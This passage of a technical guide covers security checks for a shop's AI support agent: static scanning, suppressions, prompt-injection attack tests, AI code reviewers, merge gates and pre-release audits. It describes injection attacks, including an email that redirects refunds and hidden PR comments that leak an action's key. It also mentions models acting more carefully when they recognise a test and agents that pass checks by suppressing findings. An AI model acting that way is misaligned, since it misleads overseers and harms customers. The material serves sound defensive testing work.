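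Facebook's engineers reported in 2019 that whether developers act on a scanner's findings depends heavily on when they see them. Their scanner, Infer, at first ran every night on the whole Android codebase. The team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, but the fix rate was about 0%. The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, and the fix rate rose above 70%. The analysis and its false-alarm rate, which the team put at under 20%, were the same in both cases.

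Facebook's developers gave two reasons why reporting problems during code review works better than sending a nightly list. During review, the code is still fresh in the developer's mind, whereas acting on a nightly list means stopping other work and recalling how the old code worked. Someone also has to assign each problem on the list to the right person, who may have moved to another project or left the company, while a comment on a pull request goes straight to the person who wrote the change.

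The comparison was not a controlled experiment. The nightly list was short, and its issues were in code already running, which may have made them seem less urgent. But these factors can't easily explain a difference between almost nothing and 70%. Most of Infer's early findings were potential crashes, not security flaws, but the developers' reasons apply to security flaws as well.

Comments from automated checks have to arrive while the developer is still working on the change. Facebook aimed for 15 to 20 minutes. Agent Audit easily meets that target, but more thorough analysis may not. When Zhang, Li and colleagues ran CodeQL's 104 standard security queries on OpenClaw's 16,433 files, with a limit of four hours per query, 21 did not finish. The shop can run slow queries overnight and send any new result to the author of the change that caused it.

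### Why most alarms can be false

Flawed pull requests are rare, so even an accurate check can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the shop handles 500 pull requests in a quarter and 10 of them contain a security flaw. The table compares two invented checks. The sensitive one has 95% recall and raises false alarms on 5% of clean requests. The strict one has 80% recall and raises false alarms on 0.5%.

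| | Sensitive check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms, from 10 flawed requests | 9.5 | 8 |
| False alarms, from 490 clean requests | 24.5 | 2.45 |
| All alarms | 34 | 10.45 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 28% | 77% |

If *p* is the share of requests that are flawed, *r* is the check's recall and *f* is its false-alarm rate on clean requests, the share of alarms that are real is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is small, this share depends far more on *f* than on *r*. In the example, the sensitive check finds 1.5 more flaws than the strict one but raises 22 more false alarms. At 20 minutes each, false alarms take up about eight hours in the quarter with the sensitive check and less than one with the strict check.

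The share of alarms that are real also falls as developers submit fewer flawed pull requests. If only 2 of the 500 requests are flawed, 7% of the sensitive check's alarms are real, and 39% of the strict check's. For the same reason, the shop can't expect Agent Audit's 87% precision in daily use. The benchmark had 42 flaws in 22 samples, which left little clean code to raise false alarms.

### What should block and what should only warn

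If the sensitive check could block merges, it would block about 25 sound pull requests a quarter, and nearly three in four of its blocks would be mistakes. The strict check would block two or three sound ones, which most teams could accept, but it would miss two flawed ones.

The shop can run both checks, with the strict one blocking and the sensitive one only warning. If the sensitive check flags everything the strict one does, it adds about 24 warnings, only one or two of which are real. Zha and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in their own scanner. Removing its filters produced 369 more reports, of which 44, or about one in eight, were real flaws.

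Developers will ignore warnings that are usually wrong, so someone else should read them. Facebook's security scanner Zoncolan comments directly on a change only for the most reliable categories of finding. Less certain findings go to a security engineer on call, who can block the change, and the rest go on a list for security reviews. Only about a third of the categories were reliable enough to run on individual changes. If the shop has no security engineer on call, one person could read the warnings every day or two.

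Whether to block a pull request is best decided rule by rule. In the sample that Zhang, Li and colleagues checked, all six real findings came from narrow rules, such as one for a login check that lets everyone in by default. The broad rules that produced the most findings had no real ones in the sample. A rule is a good candidate for blocking if it is narrow, the flaw would be serious, and the pull request's author can fix it immediately. The shop might apply these criteria as follows.

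| Finding | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tool function pastes its input into a database query | Block | The pattern is specific and the repair is quick |
| A working key appears in the code | Block | After a merge the key stays in the repository's history, so the shop has to replace it |
| The refund limit is missing or above $200 | Block, until a release audit approves the new limit | The rule is exact and rarely wrong |
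| An MCP server has broad file access | Warn | All six of Agent Audit's false alarms on the benchmark came from its MCP configuration rules |
| Code inserts a customer's text into the standing instructions | Warn | The risk depends on the text and on the tools available |
| A test file contains something like a key | Inform | It is usually a dummy |

The shop can be stricter where a missed flaw would cost the most. If only 50 of the 500 pull requests touch the refund code, letting the sensitive check block those would cause two or three false alarms a quarter.

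Agent Audit's `--fail-on` option fails a build based on a finding's severity, such as "high", regardless of its confidence tier, which describes how likely the flaw is to be real. A serious but doubtful finding could therefore block a merge unless the team filters the results by tier. The CI job should also fail if the scanner crashes or never starts, because GitHub accepts skipped checks as well as passed ones.

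### Baselines, suppressions and expiry

A team that adds a scanner to an existing project will get many findings at once. Agent Audit reported 155 in the agent framework crewAI, for example. If every finding blocked merges, work would stop. To avoid this, the team can save the current findings to a file, called a baseline, so that later scans fail only on new ones.

The baseline also makes it easy to forget old findings. The shop's lookup function has been unsafe since launch, so its flaw would go into the baseline on the first day and never block anything. Someone should fix the block-tier findings before saving the file. Each remaining entry needs an owner and a repair date. An ordinary pull request should not be able to change the baseline, or a developer could add a flaw and its exemption together.

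A suppression makes the scanner ignore a particular finding, usually because a developer considers it a false alarm. The example entry on Agent Audit's repository page specifies the rule, the files and a reason, but no expiry date. It covers everything in a folder called `auth`, including any flawed code someone adds there later.

Suppressions tend to stay in the code after the reason for them is gone. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined ten Python projects and found that 50.8% of the suppressions no longer hid any warning. The number of suppressions kept growing over time. Of 1,537 suppressions the researchers traced over time, 59 had later hidden new warnings, at least 184 in all, probably unintentionally. Most of these warnings concerned code quality and style, so the figures for security rules may differ.

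Alert rules in security monitoring show the same pattern. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of such rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. An exclusion was just as likely to persist when its rule was the only one covering a type of attack. Of the exclusions based on a file path, 64% would let an attacker avoid the alert by choosing the right file name. Suppressing a code scanner's warnings for a whole folder creates a similar weakness.

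The reason given for a suppression also needs checking. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, found that false alarms accounted for only a small share of the suppressions they studied, and that developers used many of the others to put off work on the code. Coding agents add a risk, because an agent told to make the checks pass can do so by suppressing the finding.

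Each of the shop's suppressions should cover one rule in one function and give a reason, the name of an approver other than the author, and an expiry date no more than 90 days away, so that somebody has to review it again. Agent Audit's documented format has no field for the date, so a short script in the CI system would have to enforce it. When a suppression expires, the script runs the scanner without it. If the finding is gone, the script opens a pull request to delete the suppression, which would remove about half of them if the shop's code resembles the projects that Hu and colleagues studied. If the finding is still there, the owner has to fix it or ask for a new approval. Until then, the script should block only changes to the affected file, so that an old exception doesn't hold up developers working elsewhere.

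## Attack tests and AI reviewers on pull requests

Static checks will probably miss the attack path through the shop's customer notes, so the CI system has to run the agent to find it. An attack test puts hostile content where the agent will read it and records what the agent does. A team can also have a second language model review the proposed change for flaws. Both methods find flaws that pattern matching can't, but their results vary from run to run, so a team has to be careful about letting them block a merge.

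### Turning a stored attack into a test

The email with the false news of a changed card becomes a CI test in six steps.

1. **Fix the environment.** The CI system starts the agent in a fresh container with the pinned model, invented customers and empty notes. A stand-in for the refund tool records each call and pays nothing.
2. **Plant the content.** The test puts the email in the agent's inbox, among ordinary ones.
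3. **Give the agent normal work.** The agent answers the day's emails. Because this attack takes effect later, the test then moves the clock forward a week and sends a refund request from the same customer.
4. **Check the tool log.** The run fails if the log contains a refund to any card except the one that paid for the order.
5. **Repeat the run**, since the agent may resist the attack once and fall for it the next time.
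6. **Compare the result with the last accepted version**, to see whether the pull request caused the problem.

The test checks the log instead of the agent's reply. Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, written for contributors to Google's command-line coding agent, likewise tells them to check tool calls and ignore the wording of answers. Its validator also rejects any test that doesn't expect at least one tool call. Attack tests need a similar rule, because an agent that crashes on start-up issues no refunds and would pass a test that looks only for wrong ones. The shop's test should also require the agent to look up the order and answer the customer.

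*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests, including past failures, that runs again whenever the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking changes. The team looks for newly broken constraints and accepts differences in wording. Rerunning the old version on the same day is safer than relying on its stored results, because the supplier may have updated the model in the meantime, and the effects of that update would then be blamed on the pull request.

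Some tests don't need a model. Once the refund code enforces the $200 limit, a test can call the refund tool directly with $201 and check for a refusal. One run is enough and costs almost nothing. *Chronicle* (2026) applies this idea to whole incidents. It records the model's responses and the tools' results in a failed run, then replays them while the changed code runs for real. On a small sample of six recorded failures, full replay made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row. The tests failed without the repair and passed with it. Because replay reuses the model's old answers, it can test a repair to the refund code but not a rewording of the prompt.

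### How many runs are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| True success rate | 5 runs | 20 runs | 149 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 95% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

About two times out of three, twenty runs would miss an attack that works 2% of the time. Such an attack is still worth finding, because attackers can repeat their attempts. Someone who sends the shop 50 of these emails has a 64% chance that at least one works.

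If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) for small *p*. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* runs without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. The bound is about 15% after 20 clean runs and 1% after 300. It applies only to the email, environment and model version tested, and a reworded email may have a different success rate.

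*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore gives tests three possible verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. If the shop wants an attack success rate below 2%, 20 clean runs are inconclusive.

It takes more runs to show that one version is worse than another. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. That estimate is about right if the team already knows that the old version passes 90% of the time. If the team has to estimate both rates, it needs a little over 200 runs of each version.

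That would take too long for a pull request. For attacks that have never worked against the accepted version, the shop can use a simpler rule and block the merge after any success until someone has looked at it. Sometimes the weakness will turn out to be older than the pull request, and the attack will have succeeded this time by chance. The shop still needs to fix it, though not necessarily in that pull request.

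### Tests that fail for no good reason

If the shop has 50 tests and each fails wrongly 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of them blocks a clean change is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. Developers would soon learn to rerun failed tests without reading the results. They may already do this, since Bhardwaj cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects came from unreliable tests.

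An attack test fails wrongly when it reports a forbidden effect that never happened, for example because the stand-in mail server timed out or the script misread the log. A refund to the wrong card is a real failure even if the other 19 runs were clean. The CI system can safely repeat a run after a technical error, and if errors are independent, one automatic repeat cuts the 39% to about 0.5%. But it should never repeat a run to clear a forbidden effect, because an attack that works 10% of the time would fail on the repeat nine times out of ten, and the flaw would get through.

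New tests need a trial period. Gemini CLI's contributors run each new test at least three times, mark it as "usually passes" and promote it only after nightly results show that it is stable. Three runs catch only very unreliable tests, since a test that wrongly fails 10% of the time still passes all three 73% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, the shop needs 300 clean runs to show that a test's error rate is below 1%, which takes 15 nights at 20 runs a night.

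The gate needs a test as well. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a test on deliberately worsened versions of a support-ticket application, with 60 samples in each of two datasets. Removing key safety constraints cut policy compliance by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate rejected both versions. It also rejected a milder change that lowered compliance by two points in one dataset. With 60 samples, two points is about one ticket, so a gate that sensitive will probably stop some harmless changes too. The shop can run a similar test by opening a pull request that deletes the safety instructions from the prompt, and if the build passes, the attack tests are not working.

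### A small set by day and a large set at night

Bhardwaj's experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents a run, but he estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. The table assumes that the shop's agent costs five cents a run and that the shop again handles 500 pull requests a quarter.

| | On each pull request | Every night |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks | 10 | 50 |
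| Runs of each | 5 | 20 |
| Cost each time | $2.50 | $50 |
| Cost per quarter | $1,250 | $4,500 |
| Chance of seeing an attack that works half the time | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance of seeing an attack that works 2% of the time | 10% | 33%, or 96% over eight nights |

The small set finds changes that break a defence outright, such as deleting the safety instructions. If that caused a drop as large as the one in *LLM Readiness Harness*, the first run or two would probably show it. The set should include at least one attack on every tool that moves money or private data. The nightly set finds defences that have become slightly weaker. Running all 50 attacks 149 times on every pull request would find those sooner, but it would cost about $370 each time and $186,000 a quarter.

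If an agent costs $5 a run, the small set alone would cost $250 per pull request. Sequential testing, which stops as soon as the result is clear, cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. It helps less with attack tests that pass, because one successful attack is enough to stop and report a failure, but a pass needs all its runs. A team with an expensive agent would do better to skip the attack tests on pull requests that can't affect the agent's behaviour, and to rely more on direct tests of the tools.

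Nightly failures also have to reach the right person, or they will go unfixed like those on Facebook's nightly list. The shop merges about six pull requests a day. When an attack starts to work, a script can test it on the version produced by each merge and send the result to the author of the change that let it in. At 149 runs per version, this costs about $45.

### Attacks that age and models that recognise a test

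*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes how the reported weaknesses shifted between parts of the system within a few months, and how attackers found many ways around a single faulty assumption. A fix that blocks only the exact wording of a stored attack will pass that test but leave the system open to variants. The shop can record each attack's goal and route as well as its text, and have someone write new versions when advisories describe a new technique. The old versions should stay in the nightly set in case a flaw returns.

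A model may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. An inbox with three customers, all named Test User, is an obvious clue. More runs would only make the wrong estimate more precise, because every run contains the same clue. The shop can instead build the test inbox from real emails with the personal details replaced, and run some attacks in both the realistic and the artificial version. If the agent resists attacks better in the artificial inbox, the shop shouldn't trust the results from that inbox. The $200 limit in the refund code works whether or not the model recognises the test.

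### How much AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer is a language model, usually an agent, that reads a proposed change and the surrounding code, then comments on the change. Unlike a scanner, it can consider what the code is supposed to do. The evidence on how well AI reviewers work has changed a lot within a year, and the results depend heavily on the task.

Lv and colleagues report one of the poorest results. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a version of OpenClaw with 20 known flaws, and in three runs it found none, two and two. It missed nearly all of them even though they were public and could have been in its training data. Inside the researchers' own AgentLens workflow, the model found 15. However, this test involved searching a whole codebase, which is a different job from reviewing one change.

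Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested AI reviewers on 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each reviewer received the change, its description and the repository, with no hint about the flaw. A finding counted only if it explained the flaw's cause. Six of the eight models they tested appear below.

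| Model | Flaws found | Cost per review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The differences among the top four models could be due to chance, so price and speed are better reasons for choosing between them. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. The models also improve quickly. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

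In 68% of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A developer who followed such a comment might fix something harmless and merge the real flaw. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) also distinguishes blocking a bad change from identifying what is wrong with it.

The shop should expect less than 78%. The projects in Yang and colleagues' study use C, C++ and Rust, where many flaws are memory errors, and the models found nearly three in four of those. They found only about half of the logic errors, which are closer to the shop's problems. They found fewer than four in ten of the flaws whose cause was spread over five or more files.

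Results from inside a company are lower. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested models on 40 pull requests that had introduced confirmed flaws at Airbnb, using the company's production review prompt. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18%. These are older models, and with only 40 cases the margins of error are wide (38% to 67% for GPT-5.5).

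Opus 4.7 failed in a way that is more worrying for agent systems. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, it opened no files and reported nothing. Most of these were tiny changes, such as a one-line parameter, a new feature switch or an edit to a settings file. Many of the riskiest changes to the shop's agent look like this. The prompt may be partly to blame, since it told the reviewer that missing a theoretical problem was better than raising a false alarm. The same three models found 61%, 71% and 37% of a similar set of flaws when they were given a snapshot of the code and told to audit it in stages.

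Teams can make this worse by trying to save money. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that sends changes of up to ten lines to one general reviewer and a coordinator, without the security specialist. Changes to files with security-related names always get the full review, but a file of prompts might not have such a name. The shop should add its prompts, tool descriptions, MCP settings and permission files to the list of files that always get the full review.

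Practitioners' impressions are more favourable than the Airbnb figures. In *Collapsing the Security Review Cycle*, Anderson estimates that language models still miss about 20% of critical bugs. Anderson's firm, Sigma Prime, which audits blockchain software, still spends about 60% of its audit time on manual review to find the bugs that models miss. Anderson gives no data for the 20% estimate, and its similarity to the 22% that Grok 4.6 missed is probably a coincidence, because the code and the types of flaw are so different.

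A product sold for security review doesn't necessarily improve a model's recall. Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 points, mainly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points at about ten times the cost. The shop can repeat the Airbnb test on a small scale by finding the pull requests that introduced its own past flaws and checking whether a reviewer spots them. It should also count false alarms, because neither study measured precision, and without it the shop can't tell whether a reviewer is accurate enough to block merges.

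Prices differ even more than recall. Cloudflare paid an average of $1.19 per review and reviewed each change an average of 2.7 times as developers updated it. At that rate, the shop's 500 pull requests would cost about $1,600 a quarter. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a managed service that uses several agents and checks their findings, averages $15 to $25 per review, so reviewing each pull request once would cost $7,500 to $12,500 a quarter. There seems to be no published comparison of what the two find.

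### Why the reviewer needs so few permissions

Anyone who can open a pull request can write text that the AI reviewer will read, whether in the code, its comments or the description, so the reviewer is as exposed to prompt injection as the shop's support agent. Microsoft (2026) observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories, including instructions in comments that are invisible on the web page. It also found a weakness in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude inside the CI system. The action isolated the tool that runs commands but not the one that reads files, so an attacker could use injected instructions to obtain the action's own key. Anthropic fixed this six days after Microsoft reported it.

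Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", under which an AI workflow should have at most two of these three: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. An ordinary review bot has all three, because it reads the submitted change, holds an API key for the model and posts comments.

The shop can split the AI review into two jobs. The first runs the model with read-only access to the code and writes the findings to a file. This job holds no keys, and its only connection is to a relay that adds the model key to each request. The second job runs no model. It checks the file's format and posts the comments. An attacker may still influence the comments, but the model has no keys to leak and cannot change the code.

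Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review*, a separate action for GitHub, needs only permission to read the code and write comments. Its documentation still warns that it is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Even a team's internal pull requests may contain untrusted text, because coding agents also open pull requests and may copy in text from a web page or a customer's email.

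Filters and warnings reduce the risk somewhat. Cloudflare deletes any text in a description that imitates the markers its prompts use to separate sections. *A Nine-Agent Bedrock Security Pipeline for Every Pull Request*, by the security engineer moizxsec, recommends telling each reviewer to treat everything in the repository as data and to report any attempt to give it orders. The reviewer is an agent too, so it needs its own attack tests. The same engineer suggests opening a test pull request that tries to give the reviewer orders.

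### Letting ordinary code decide the merge

A model shouldn't make the final decision on a merge, because someone may have manipulated it and because it could give a different answer if it reviewed the same change again. A short script with fixed rules gives the same answer every time, and people can read it.

Anthropic lets its customers decide whether findings from its Code Review service should block a pull request. The findings never approve or block one themselves, and the check always ends as "neutral", even if the review crashes. Because GitHub accepts a neutral result from a required check, requiring this check would not stop a change with serious findings. A team that wants to block such changes has to read the severity counts in its own CI system. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* also keeps approval by a code owner, a person responsible for that part of the code, as a separate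 requirement.

Cloudflare gives its models more influence. A coordinating model judges how serious each finding is, and a fixed table turns those judgments into approval or a block. One critical finding blocks the merge, but a single warning doesn't. In 30 days, the system reviewed 48,095 changes, and engineers overrode it on 288 of them, or 0.6%. The low rate means the system rarely gets in engineers' way, partly because Cloudflare designed it to lean toward approval, but the rate is little help in estimating how many flaws get through.

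In moizxsec's pipeline, a Python script decides whether a pull request can merge. It blocks the merge if every reviewer crashes, and if the checking model dismisses a serious finding, another rule restores it for a person to examine. One of these safeguards caught a pull request whose description tried to manipulate the reviewers. However, moizxsec overstates the protection in writing that the model cannot influence the gate, because the script relies on findings that the models produce. If an attacker manipulates all the models into reporting nothing, the script has little basis for blocking the merge.

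The shop can avoid this by letting the AI reviewer raise objections but never give approval.

| Result | What the merge script does |
|---|---|
| A static check reports a block-tier flaw, or a direct test of the refund tool fails | Blocks the merge |
| An attack run produces a forbidden effect | Blocks until someone has compared it with the last accepted version |
| The test environment breaks | Repeats the run once, then blocks and alerts the CI system's owner |
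| The AI reviewer reports a serious flaw | Waits until someone other than the author has read the finding |
| The AI reviewer reports nothing | Changes nothing; every other requirement still applies |
| The AI reviewer crashes or never starts | Tries once more, then asks for a human review |
| The change touches prompts, tools, permissions or CI files | Requires a code owner's approval |

If the shop's records later show that nearly all of the reviewer's serious findings are real, it can let them block merges directly.

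The CI system should load this script from the main version of the repository, because otherwise a pull request could rewrite the rules that apply to it. The reviewer's instructions need the same protection. Anthropic's service reads `REVIEW.md`, which can list folders and types of finding for the reviewer to skip. Each of these entries has the same effect as a suppression in a code scanner and needs the same limits.

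## The full checklist before a release

The merge script checks one change at a time. Before a release, the shop's security staff examine the whole system, including parts that no pull request contains, such as the permissions that the payment provider stores for the refund key. Someone then decides whether the new version may go live.

### From a fixed version to a signature

A pre-release audit has eight steps.

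1. **Fix the version.** The team builds a release candidate and writes a manifest, a file that names the exact code, harness, model version, prompts, tool-description hashes and settings. Developers can keep working, but their changes wait for the next release.
2. **List components and permissions.** The inventory that the shop made for pinning supplies the components. Staff export the permissions directly from the payment provider and the database, because the code shows only which permissions the agent uses, and it may hold others.
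3. **Choose the items that apply.** The shop trains no models, so it can leave out most items about training data. Each omission needs a one-sentence reason.
4. **Test each item** on the candidate, with settings as close as possible to the live ones.
5. **Collect evidence.** The tester saves logs, test output and exported settings under the candidate's number. A colleague should be able to reach the same verdict from these files without asking the tester.
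6. **Fix what failed**, starting with flaws that expose money or private data.
7. **Retest.** Every repair creates a new candidate. Staff repeat the failed test, the other tests of the repaired part and all the attack tests.
8. **Sign off.** A named person approves or refuses the release. If that person accepts a failure, the record gives the reason, the owner of the repair and the date on which the acceptance expires.

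A team that skips the first step can easily test Monday's prompt and ship Thursday's.

### Making "tools are secure" testable

Many checklists contain an item like "tools are secure". Two honest testers could disagree about whether the shop passes and have no way to settle it. The shop can replace that item with narrower ones, each with a method, evidence, a pass condition and an owner.

| Item | Method | Evidence | Pass condition | Owner |
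|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order lookup treats its input as data | Send ordinary and malformed order numbers from two test customers | Database log | Each customer gets their own orders and nothing else | Back-end developer |
| The refund key has a $200 limit | In the payment provider's test system, use the key without the agent to request $200, then $201 | The provider's two responses | The provider accepts the first and refuses the second | Payments lead |
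| An email cannot change the card that receives a refund | Run the stored attack on the customer notes and five variants, 50 times each | Tool log | No refund goes to a card that didn't pay for the order | Security engineer |
| The agent uses only approved tool descriptions | Change one word of the tracking tool's description on a stand-in server | Harness log | The harness withholds the tool and opens a pull request | Platform engineer |

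The test in the second row finds the flaw that code scanners couldn't detect. It tests the key directly because a limit in the refund tool would hide an overly powerful key, and an attacker who stole the key wouldn't use the tool. If the provider can't limit a key to $200, the shop can put the key in a small separate service that enforces the limit, and give the agent access only to that service. The test then applies to the service.

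The third row takes 300 runs, which cost about $15 at five cents each. If the attack fails in all of them, its average success rate over the six versions is probably below 1%. For any one version, 50 failed attempts only show that the rate is probably below about 6%.

### OWASP's 191 requirements

A team can start from OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which reached version 1.0 in 2026 and has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Agents and MCP each have a chapter, and others cover memory, access control, the supply chain and logging. For each requirement, a companion wiki describes the attacks the requirement is meant to stop, the audit steps and evidence, and known gaps in the available tools.

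Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for production systems that deal with customers or personal data, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other attractive targets. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, and the shop clearly belongs at that level.

Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one so that a stolen copy stops working. The shop could verify this in four steps.

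1. List every credential that the agent uses to identify itself to another system, with the interval at which the shop has promised to replace it.
2. Export the creation dates from the systems that issued the credentials.
3. Check that each credential is younger than its interval.
4. Try the previous credential in the test system and confirm that the system refuses it.

The evidence is the export and the refusal. A ten-year interval would also count as a "defined schedule", so the shop has to set a sensible maximum, say 90 days. The overly broad refund key would pass too if somebody replaced it on time with an equally broad one. Because a requirement covers only the property it names, the shop's own item about the $200 limit stays on the list.

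The requirements on human approval need more interpretation. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a draft of the agent chapter from before version 1.0, requires blocking irreversible actions "until an explicit human approval is received and verified". It gives financial transfers as an example and puts the requirement at Level 1. Read literally, this would require a person to approve every refund, and the shop would lose most of the benefit of its agent. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary by Beard, a consultant at the testing company LRQA, describes the final chapter as requiring approval for "high-impact actions". The shop still has to decide whether a $40 refund to the original card is high-impact. It could reasonably decide that it isn't, require approval only above $200, and have the person who signs the release accept that decision in writing.

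A test of the approval step should try acting without an approval and misusing one. Under the draft, each approval should be tied to the exact action, usable once and valid for a limited time. A tester can approve a $250 refund, change the amount to $2,500 and submit the same approval. The system should reject that refund, a second use of the approval for the original $250, and a refund submitted with a new approval after it has expired.

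Beard also lists a requirement to screen MCP tool responses for injected instructions before they enter the model's context. To test this, the shop can have a stand-in tracking server add a harmless, recognisable instruction to a parcel's status, then check whether it is still in the text the harness passes to the model. If it is, the screening failed, even if the model ignored the instruction. Passing this test doesn't prove the screen would stop a cleverer instruction, so the limits on the refund tool still matter.

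The version number belongs in an audit record because requirement numbers changed between the draft and the final version. C9.4.3 covered audit logs that reveal tampering in the draft, but it covers credential rotation in the final version. The draft's rotation requirement was C9.4.4, which also required replacing credentials after any sign of compromise. Without a version number, "C9.4.3: pass" in an old report could refer to either the logging or the rotation requirement.

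Suppose 80 of the 191 requirements apply to the shop and each takes half an hour. One person would need 40 hours, or a full week. If CI already produces the evidence for 50 of them, the other 30 take about two days. The first audit will take longer because somebody has to write the tests.

### Testing whole paths

A checklist tests items one by one, so it can miss an attack like the one through the customer notes, which passes through several parts that each look acceptable. AgentLens, the tool Lv and colleagues tested on Langflow and Aider, looks for attacks that span several parts. It is meant for a trusted auditor who has the agent's code, prompts, settings and permissions, and can run the agent in a closed test environment.

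AgentLens first turns the agent into a graph whose nodes are components such as tools, memory functions and connections to the model. The edges show which component calls another, passes data to it or controls when it runs. AgentLens then uses public reports of similar flaws and its own code scan to mark nodes that may be weak. It also attaches the agent's defences, including permission checks and human approvals, to the nodes they protect.

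Next, it searches for paths from places where outside text enters to dangerous operations, such as running a command or querying a database. It drops paths that lie wholly inside longer ones. If several paths share the same entry, operation and weaknesses, it keeps one. The rest get a score:

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

A path's severity is the sum of the scores of its weaknesses. Severity and length are each divided by their largest value among the remaining paths. Suppose the route through the shop's notes is both the most severe and the longest, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. A direct route from an email to a refund, with 60% of the severity and 60% of the length, scores 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24. The auditor would test the notes route first. Ranking only matters when there isn't time to test every path, and Lv and colleagues tested all the paths they kept.

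Finally, AgentLens runs the agent. A language model writes a test for each path and places it within an ordinary task of up to five steps, because some operations become available only after earlier ones. A path counts as a flaw only if the run produces a violation the researchers defined in advance, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder. Security experts then check the findings by hand.

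Lv and colleagues applied this to five widely used coding agents.

| Agent | Lines of code | Possible weak points | Paths tested | Confirmed flaws | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 60 | 19 | 8 | 51 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 83 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 303 | 12 | 12 | 52 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 58 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 31 | 11 | 10 | 35 |

It confirmed 44 flaws on 70 paths in an average of 40 minutes per agent. Twelve have received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. The number of possible weak points was a poor guide to the number of real flaws. Goose had nearly ten times as many possible weak points as Roo-Code but only two more flaws. Time didn't rise with the size of the code, which makes the method practical before a release.

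The flaws vary in seriousness. In one Aider case, a project's documentation contained an internal network address. Aider asked the user to confirm the request, but it didn't check where the address led. The simulated user had also asked Aider to fetch the address, so the run proves that the check is missing but is weaker evidence that planted documentation alone could cause the request.

The tests on the five agents also can't show how many flaws AgentLens missed, because nobody knows the total. To measure that, the researchers built the OpenClaw benchmark, on which AgentLens found 15 of 20 known flaws and raised no false alarms. They chose public flaws with clear consequences that they could reproduce on Linux, and left out duplicates with the same root cause. Published, reproducible flaws may be easier to find than unknown ones, so AgentLens's recall on a new agent is probably below 75%.

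Results also vary a little between runs. Five runs on the same graph of Aider found seven or eight flaws each, 7.2 on average. Removing any one of four parts (the weakness marks, the defences, the paths or the multi-step tasks) lowered the number of flaws found.

The shop's staff can still use the method by hand, even though their agent isn't a coding agent and its notes attack unfolds over a week. Outside text enters through emails and the tracking tool's descriptions and responses. The dangerous operations are paying a refund, looking up an order and sending data to the delivery company. With so few of each, two people could draw all the paths in an afternoon, mark the defence on each one and write a test for any path without one. A path without a successful attack stays on the list for the next release, because failed attempts don't prove it is safe.

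### Whether a checklist helps people find flaws

The best direct evidence on checklists is discouraging. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 developers reviewed the same 160-line code change, which registered users on a website. It contained two planted flaws. One wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to a log when the database returned an error. The other protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups.

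| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw | Share of all planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
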